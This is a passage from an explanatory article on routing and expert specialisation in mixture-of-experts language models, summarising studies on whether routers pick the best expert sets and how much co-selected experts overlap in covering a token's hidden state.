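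The architecture limits how far these results apply to other models. A one-direction expert is equivalent to a single neuron of an ordinary expert, given its own entry in the router. The result resembles the finding that one neuron can control verb tense in a translation network without experts. An expert in the 2017 translation network contains 2,048 neurons, which the router can only switch on together, so the expert could easily mix several roles even if many of its neurons had clear ones.

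The models also have only 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers don't claim that the results carry over to larger models or full-sized experts. The type of router seems less important, since steering raised the probability of geographical words by up to 293% in a model with an ordinary linear router.

### Would other experts have served the token better?

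Blocking an expert shows what depends on it, but not whether a different choice would have been better. Yoon and colleagues tested this by replacing the router's choice for one token in one layer with other sets of the same number of experts. They used the models' own correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For each token, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts, took the new top k, and repeated this 32 times. They judged each set by the probability the model gave to the next token in the correct solution.

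The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rows divide tokens by the average probability under the alternative sets.

| Average probability | Share of tokens | Router's choice is the best of 33 | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

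For nearly four-fifths of the tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered, which may partly explain why models can do well with arbitrary routing. For the hardest tokens, the best alternative gave 20.4 percentage points more probability than the router's choice. The gap was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11.4 and 12.8 points. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, it was between 11.8 and 24.9 points.

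On difficult tokens, the router did about as well as a random choice among its preferred experts. It picked the best of the 33 sets only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% expected by chance, but its choice was among the best ten 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's choice, so that choice is probably a typical set, seldom the best or the worst. The probability for the router's choice also closely tracked the average for the alternatives.

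The size of the gap also partly reflects the method. With 32 tries, some set will usually favour the token in the solution, even if another token would have worked just as well. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the room for improvement.

To see whether a better router could find such sets, they retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 correct solutions, teaching it to prefer sets that had lowered the error. The models then solved slightly more competition problems. On the original solutions, the router's choice was the best for 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability on these tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The tokens counted as hardest also changed slightly, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The retraining suggests that the router is part of the problem, but apparently a small part, or one that is hard to correct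 this way.

For routing specialisation, the study implies that a consistent pattern of routing need not be a good one. It also gives some support to functional specialisation, because different sets of experts give such different probabilities for a hard token that the experts can't be interchangeable. But the router often fails to send a token to the experts best suited to it, so the tokens an expert usually receives may be a poor guide to where it would be most useful.

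### Overlap among experts chosen together

Most of these models send each token to several experts, which may divide the work on that token. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested whether each chosen expert covers a different part of the token's hidden state. They summarised the tokens routed to each expert by 128 directions. In six models, the directions for two different experts differed about as much as one expert's overall directions differed from those of small groups of similar tokens it received, so the experts' inputs overlap heavily. Even so, in all 18 layers tested, the chosen set of experts matched a token better than other sets of equally busy experts. The part of the hidden state that those other sets failed to cover was typically 28% larger.

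They then separated an expert's own fit from the effect of the company it keeps. Let ρ be the share of a hidden state's squared length that the experts chosen so far leave uncovered. If adding an expert reduces this to ρ′, the expert's contribution is

q = (ρ − ρ′)/ρ

Suppose the experts ranked above a chosen expert leave 0.50 uncovered. The chosen expert would reduce this to 0.40, and the strongest expert that the router did not choose would reduce it to 0.42. Measured as the share of the uncovered amount that each removes, their contributions are 0.20 and 0.16, so the chosen expert leads by 0.04. Suppose a different set of higher-ranked experts leaves 0.60 uncovered, which the chosen expert would reduce to 0.42 and the unchosen one to 0.48. The contributions are then 0.30 and 0.20, and the lead is 0.10. The chosen expert contributes more in both cases, but its lead is smaller with the higher-ranked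 experts that the router actually selected.

Tian and colleagues found this pattern in all 39 comparisons, across different layers and ranks in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE. Each expert chosen for a token is well suited to it, but the chosen experts overlap considerably in what they do. This contradicts the simple view that one expert handles a noun's gender, say, and another its number, along separate directions.

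Tian and colleagues estimated each expert's directions from tokens that the router had sent to it, so new tokens sent there will naturally tend to fit them. The chosen experts' lead over the others therefore confirms that routing is consistent, as *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* would predict, but doesn't show that the chosen expert predicts the next token better. This is compatible with the poor routing choices that Yoon and colleagues found.

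In one test, the researchers kept each token's route fixed and added its experts one at a time. Adding the next expert improved prediction in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second expert reduced the error by 0.091 and adding the eighth by only 0.003. Overlapping inputs therefore don't make the lower-ranked experts redundant, because two experts can compute different things from similar hidden states. Replacing the top expert did more harm than replacing the seven lower-ranked experts together in seven of the nine layers tested, but the reverse was true in the last layer of OLMoE.

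In all three runs of a small training experiment, models that used two of eight experts per token predicted text better than models that used one of four experts, each twice as wide. Both designs used almost the same amount of computation, but the first also had more experts to choose from, which may explain its advantage.

These tests are evidence that the lower-ranked experts are useful, but not that each has a particular function, because Tian and colleagues measured overall prediction error, not different kinds of error. The tests also count somewhat against modularity, at least in how experts cover the hidden state, because an expert's contribution depends on which others the router has chosen. Removing an expert changes which experts the remaining ones are combined with, so Tian and colleagues recommend testing each removal on the model's output instead of relying on how similar two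 experts look.
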